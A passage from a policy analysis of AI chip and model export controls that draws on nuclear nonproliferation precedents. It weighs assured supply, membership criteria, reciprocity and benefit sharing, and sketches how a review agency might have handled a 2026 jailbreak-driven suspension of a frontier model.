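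A country should also build in the opposite order in AI. India had to start with mines, heavy-water plants and fuel factories before it could have a reactor of its own. In AI, a country can start with the finished product by downloading an open-weight model, then learn to adapt it, run it and perhaps train a successor. Chip factories come last, if at all. Export controls may not stop such models from spreading. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption as a munition, but the software spread anyway, and Washington had dropped most of the controls by 2000. However, encryption ran on any office computer, while Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. A government that controls chips therefore still has some influence over who can use a model that anyone may copy.

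## Designing controls that middle powers would accept

The United States can restrict AI chip exports on its own, but it needs other governments' help to track where the chips go and who uses them. A host government can inspect data centres, keep import records and prosecute smugglers far more easily than US officials can. Its willingness to help depends largely on how secure its own supply is, how countries qualify for access, whether the supplier also accepts limits, and what members of the arrangement share.

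### Assured supply

Foreign users of Claude Fable 5 had no notice of the June 2026 order, no specific reason for it and nobody to appeal to. Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate standing assurances like those that cover energy and defence supplies, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, remedies and exceptions for allies. These procedures matter more than a promise of supply, which Tarapur suggests is not enough by itself.

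When Washington wants to move a country into a stricter licensing group, its reasons have usually built up over months, so giving 90 or 180 days' warning does little harm. Buyers might stockpile chips in the meantime, but a supplier could cap their orders at the previous year's level. In an emergency, however, advance notice mostly helps attackers. A workable agreement would therefore promise long notice for policy changes and a fast, reviewable procedure for emergencies.

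Controls that protect existing users would let a hospital or ministry keep a service it already relies on while new customers wait. Woodward and Rogoyski want developers to build systems that keep allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders connected when general access stops. The US government improvised something similar two weeks into the June controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a second letter, dated 26 June, that exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, the model that ordinary customers used. Such exceptions carry some risk, since an attacker can steal a protected user's account.

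Requiring written grounds would force officials to match an order's scope to its reason. According to Mayer Brown, the June order rested partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied to every foreigner. With that requirement in place, officials would have had to explain why that danger justified cutting off someone in Canada. They could publish the type of danger but show the jailbreak only to reviewers with security clearance.

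Appeals are especially weak at present. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export control decisions from the usual law on court review of government agencies, so a challenger has to argue that officials exceeded their powers. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, made that argument when it sued on 23 June. Its case is plausible because the law on remote access is unsettled, as a Harvard Law Review essay points out. An agreement could give foreign governments a more direct remedy by letting an independent panel check whether an order was broader than its stated grounds required.

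Nuclear suppliers have also backed their promises with a physical stock. The IAEA owns a fuel bank in eastern Kazakhstan that holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough for one full load of a large reactor. Donors gave $150 million for it, and the uranium arrived in late 2019. A country can buy from the bank if exceptional circumstances have stopped its normal supply and it cannot find another seller. Buyers pay the market price, which lets the IAEA restock. Its director general applies published conditions, so governments do not vote on each request in the middle of a dispute. Buyers keep their right to enrich uranium themselves.

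But India cannot use the fuel bank, because a buyer must have full-scope safeguards. The bank therefore excludes a country that has suffered a cut-off, while protecting countries that have already accepted the rules. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa abstained when the IAEA's board approved the bank in 2010. Some developing countries feared that suppliers would later use it as a reason to deny them enrichment technology.

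A reserve of compute could copy the uranium bank's international ownership, published conditions and location outside the main supplier's territory. An international body could own a data centre, run open-weight models there and give priority to members whose supply had stopped. Unlike uranium, which can be stored for decades, chips lose much of their value within a few years even if nobody uses them, so the reserve would have to rent them out in normal times and reclaim them in an emergency.

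The reserve's size would also be a problem. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a large cluster imply a cost of $30,000 to $50,000 per GPU. The fuel bank's $150 million would buy 3,000 to 5,000 GPUs, enough for roughly 45 to 80 copies of Kimi K3 at the recommended minimum of 64 chips each. That might keep essential services going in a few small countries, but not in India. American re-export rules would also still apply to the chips, so the US government would have to promise in advance not to use those rules against the reserve. The IAEA faced a similar difficulty because Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the agency signed transit agreements with Russia and China.

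For closed models, the nearest equivalent of a reserve would be a copy of the weights deposited with an international custodian, who would run the model for members if the supplier cut them off. Developers would probably resist, since anyone who stole that copy would have the whole product. In 2024 no AI company had security good enough to reliably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The custodian would also have to stop running any model that its supplier withdrew because it was dangerous, so the deposit could protect members only against cut-offs over trade or foreign policy.

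Even a well-drafted assurance has a loophole, because the supplier will insist on an exception for emergencies and can call almost anything an emergency. Deadlines and outside review would limit this, but a government that badly wanted to cut off a country could still do so for a few weeks.

### Membership

The November 2026 rule requires licences for five named countries. Officials can write such a list quickly and exporters can easily understand it, but a government on the list cannot tell what would get it removed. Singapore was listed even though it had let American officials inspect a suspect company. Published criteria would give governments something to work towards. The criteria might require them to control the resale of chips, record who imports them and admit inspectors to large data centres. Malaysia, which lacked proper import records, would have had a reason to start keeping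 them.

Washington's policy on models gives foreign governments even less guidance. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July 2026 the administration was choosing which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In October it had still not published its framework for these decisions. Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

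When India and Pakistan applied to join the NSG in 2016, its members had to choose between setting criteria for countries outside the NPT and making exceptions for individual applicants. The group's rules list factors for members to consider, including whether the applicant belongs to the NPT or an equivalent regional treaty. India argued that NPT membership was therefore not required, and pointed out that France had been in the group long before it joined the treaty in 1992. China insisted that members agree on criteria first.

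That December Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had recently chaired the group, circulated a draft with nine commitments for applicants. They included separating civilian nuclear facilities from military ones, putting the civilian ones under safeguards, not conducting nuclear tests, and not blocking later applicants from outside the treaty.

India had already met most of the draft criteria for joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group in order to get its 2008 waiver, so Pakistan called the draft discriminatory. The head of the Arms Control Association thought the criteria demanded very little. Criteria that look general can still fit only one country, and the dispute over India became a dispute over their wording.

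The group did not adopt the draft. Even if it had, the consensus rule would have let any one of its 48 members keep India out. A new member gains the same veto, so without the promise in Grossi's draft, India could have joined first and then blocked Pakistan indefinitely.

An AI regime could admit members by a large majority, perhaps three-quarters, and make any government that opposed a qualified applicant explain why in writing. Powerful suppliers might then stay away, as France would have stayed out of the NSG without a promise of consensus. As a compromise, the regime could require consensus to change the membership criteria and a majority to apply them. The rules would still be slow to change, which is a serious weakness in a regime for AI. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes the existing export control groups as too slow for AI because of their consensus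 rule, broad membership and long update cycles.

Publishing criteria also makes evasion easier. If inspections start at 1,000 chips, a smuggler could build a data centre with 990. A country could also pass the required laws without enforcing them. Suppliers would need some power to investigate data centres below the threshold and to suspend a member that was pretending to comply, though each use of that power would make access less predictable.

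### Reciprocity

Middle powers are more likely to accept inspections if the supplier accepts some too. Under the NPT, inspectors check non-nuclear states and a board judges breaches, but nobody measures or enforces the nuclear powers' progress towards disarmament. Global nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but most of the cuts came from separate dealings between Washington and Moscow. None of the five recognised nuclear powers has disarmed.

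A middle power that gives something up today in return for a supplier's good intentions should expect a similar result. It would do better to ask for obligations with deadlines, and for the right to suspend its own obligations if the supplier misses them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more encouraging precedent, because it set the same ban for all its members and a timetable for destroying stockpiles. The United States missed its 2012 deadline but finished destroying its stockpile in 2023.

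Suppliers have accepted limited inspections before. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA, because countries such as West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage. The other four nuclear powers later made similar offers. All five can exclude facilities that matter to their national security, and the IAEA inspects only a few of the facilities they offer, so the burden is small. Johnson's offer still helped persuade industrial countries to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

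Frontier AI could be open to similar checks. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain its development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. To protect trade secrets, inspectors could examine a random sample of chips for tampering and monitor the rest remotely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* describes one method, which sends a coded message to a chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres away. An Indian government could defend these checks at home more easily if they covered data centres in both Virginia and Bengaluru.

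Washington would probably object that inspectors might be spies and that limits on American developers would help China. Companies might object too. In the 1990s, American drug makers lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study reviewed by Hatz, argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like. If they are right, middle powers cannot bring about full reciprocity by asking for it.

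Middle powers may be able to get the supplier to accept rules for its own companies. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes an independent American agency that would review every frontier model for 30 days before release. American developers would then face safety tests at home before foreigners had to accept conditions on access.

### Benefit sharing

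Restrictions are easier to accept if members also receive something. Suppliers can share chips, access to models, revenue or knowledge about safety.

Chips are the riskiest of these to give away, because the recipient can use them for almost anything and the supplier cannot easily take them back. The nuclear precedent is discouraging, since the CIRUS research reactor made the plutonium for India's first bomb. But chips could have technical limits that the reactor lacked. Makers could restrict how fast chips communicate with each other, so that a country could run models but not link thousands of chips to train a frontier model.

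Access to models is easier to withdraw and spreads less capability, but it leaves the recipient as dependent as before. Egan (2025) combines the two approaches in *Global Compute and National Security*. Washington would keep frontier training in the United States and among its closest allies, while offering other partners computing power below the frontier. It would also help those partners get useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for frontier compute. Indian officials might reasonably see this as a friendlier version of the middle tier.

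Sharing revenue would not spread dangerous capabilities directly, though a recipient could spend the money on chips. France's national AI commission has suggested a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to finance computing in developing countries. If the mechanism took 1 percent of the $700 billion that five American companies were expected to invest in 2026, it would raise about $7 billion that year, more than five times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget. The size of that sum suggests it would be hard to get companies or Congress to agree.

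Sharing safety knowledge requires giving up much less. Test methods and evaluation results would help India judge the models it uses, whoever made them. But people can also learn to use a jailbreak from a detailed report on it. Ding, whose study Hatz reviews, found that countries shared complex nuclear safety technology only when they trusted each other, because the exchange could expose their own secrets.

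Under the "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz also describes, member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly withhold key inputs from countries that stayed out. Generous benefits would weaken the objection that such clubs deepen inequality, but they would not remove it, because members that don't develop frontier AI would still depend on the decisions of those that do.

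### How the proposals compare

*Domestic frontier AI regulation* sets out the most developed plan for an international AI regime. It proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, inspect data centres and, like the IAEA, promote access to the technology. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that met the agency's standards, and a country that lost access could regain it by complying.

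*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter plan, a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training a model above a set threshold. It would rely on limits built into chips, a worldwide register of hardware, and controls on production and sales. Experts would revise the threshold as training methods improved.

The German Marshall Fund has a narrower proposal, a transatlantic working group that would settle disputes over frontier AI exports before they cause trouble. It hopes to build a wider coalition of countries that control important parts of the supply chain.

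| Proposal | Assured supply | Membership | Limits on suppliers | Benefit sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement and International AI Agency | Chips for countries that comply | Agency checks each country against its standards | Standards and audits for members' own frontier training | Agency promotes research and access |
| Compute Pause Button | No compute for training above the threshold | Global | Training limits bind the leading developers most | Protection from dangerous models |
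| Transatlantic working group | A forum for disputes over access | United States and European Union first | Shared safety requirements | Common standards for access |
| Rasser's review agency | Written findings, deadlines and court review | Allied network, with India as a possible new member | American models face review before release | Partners recognise one another's evaluations |
| Chips for Peace | Key inputs for participating states | States that accept its commitments | Members regulate frontier AI at home | Wide sharing of benefits |
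| Egan's partnerships | Compute below the frontier | Separate deals, including one for India | Few | Compute and applications |

The Secure Chips Agreement would be enforced through a buyer's main weakness, its dependence on new chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* notes that the best chips are hard to stockpile because each generation becomes outdated so quickly, so members could put pressure on a country by withholding the next one. For that reason, India would want a reserve of chips or long notice before any cutoff. The paper also acknowledges that critics may see an "unfair divide" like that of the NPT, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as buyers who might resent it.

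The Pause Button has the best answer to India's old complaint, because its limits would restrict the leading countries most. But they would also restrict India. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ operations as a possible starting threshold, and the chips reserved for Sarvam could have performed more than twice that many in six months. The United States and China would both have to agree to the limits, and neither shows any sign of doing so.

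Rasser's plan requires the least of other countries and could start with an act of Congress. Existing testing bodies from ten governments would form the core, and Rasser would add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Under this plan, India would get predictable procedures, but no guaranteed chips and no part in decisions about American models. A transatlantic group would give India even less, unless India gained influence through Pax Silica, which the German Marshall Fund suggests the group could draw on.

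### Concessions to countries that hold out

Any of these regimes would have to decide what to offer a capable country that refused to join. The 2008 waiver put more of India's reactors under inspection, but it also gave Pakistan a grievance and China an excuse. A firm refusal might have sent India back to Russia for whatever it could get. In AI, an alternative is easier to get. According to the German Marshall Fund, Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, so a country that cannot get the American model may only need to download a Chinese one and have enough chips to run it.

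Extending each concession to every member in good standing could reduce the reward for resistance. If India won 180 days' notice of new restrictions, Britain and Singapore would get it too, so no government would gain an advantage by holding out first. But this would rule out exclusive deals, which often persuade reluctant countries to join. Egan recommends "bespoke" partnerships with India and Brazil for that purpose.

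For now, though, the lack of reward for cooperating is a bigger problem than holdouts. Britain helped to test Fable 5, yet City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a source who put Britain's chances of an exemption at zero, and officials who thought any reversal would more likely apply to everyone. Middle powers will probably consider this when deciding whether to accept inspections.

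Suppliers could also set terms by capability instead of by country. If a free Chinese model does the same job, withholding an American one mainly loses the supplier a customer. If only one or two companies have a dangerous capability, refusal can prevent harm because the buyer has nowhere else to go. The strictest rules should therefore cover capabilities that are both dangerous and rare. Officials would have to revise the list of restricted capabilities as open models caught up, and the revisions would sometimes be late.

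Some capabilities probably belong on that list however much resentment this causes. If a model could guide an untrained person through making a deadly virus, open access would endanger Indians as much as Americans. The US government made a similar case in June. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, accepts that the security concern may have been genuine and argues that the order was not a kill switch aimed at allies.

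Withholding a capability is much easier to defend if the same rule applies at home. The June order legally restricted only foreigners, although an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. Project Glasswing was fairer in this respect because Anthropic chose users by their defensive work. Axios reported that Anthropic had planned to add 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

### How the June suspension might have run

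Suppose the review agency had existed in June 2026, India had joined its network, and an Indian bank was using Fable 5 to answer customers and look for flaws in its own software. Rasser proposes four levels of response, and the last column adds what each might mean for the bank.

| Finding | Response | Likely effect on the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak | Patch and monitoring | Almost none |
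| Moderate help to attackers | Narrower access and more logging | Extra checks before it can use Fable 5 on software |
| High-risk capability behind weak safeguards | Temporary restrictions until the developer fixes the problem | No software work; customer service may continue |
| Acute threat to national security | Emergency order and classified review | Loses Fable 5 and uses a fallback |

In this scenario, the agency opens a 72-hour review of the jailbreak reported by Amazon's researchers at 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, when the real order reached Anthropic. It tells Anthropic the specific claim and alerts its partners, including India. Because the agency tested Fable 5 before release, it only has to check one claim against its existing results. It also has to take Amazon's interests into account, since Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it.

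Rasser's timetable would leave the model running over the weekend, which is dangerous if the claim is true. The agency could reduce the risk by sending all cybersecurity requests to an older model until Monday. For the relaunch, Anthropic similarly arranged for Claude Opus 4.8 to handle requests that Fable 5's safeguards block. The bank's software checks would be worse for three days, but its customers would not notice.

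The agency has to choose a response by Monday evening. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) suggests four measures of a jailbreak's severity: how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report, so the jailbreak would score low on the first measure. It would probably score low on the second too, because it unlocked only a narrow task, but higher on the third, because the method was simple.

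If independent testers confirmed these results, the agency would order a patch and monitoring, and the bank would keep its access. Anthropic later trained a new safeguard that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. But the company's joint review with the government took about two weeks, so 72 hours might be too short to settle a more complicated claim.

Now suppose the testers had found a jailbreak that unlocked all of the model's hacking abilities. The agency suspends Fable 5 for both Americans and foreigners, but approved cyber defenders in member countries keep supervised access. On Monday night the bank receives a written summary of the reasons and switches to its fallback. The order lapses unless the agency publishes a full determination by 15 July.

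The bank could therefore lose the model for 30 days, longer than the 18 days of the real controls. Rasser's procedure would make an order narrower and easier to challenge, but not necessarily shorter. The automatic end date might also put a dangerous model back on sale because officials were slow. An independent panel could grant one extension and also consider an Indian request to narrow the order. Any appeal would need its own deadline of a few days, since Legion did not file its lawsuit until the eleventh day of the real controls.

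The agency would also need far more people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American testing body that Rasser would build on, has completed more than 40 evaluations but has only about 30 staff. Rasser cites an estimate that equipping it properly would cost $84 million a year. The commerce secretary, who signed the June order, can dismiss its leaders at will, so Congress would also have to give them fixed terms before foreign governments could trust the agency's findings.
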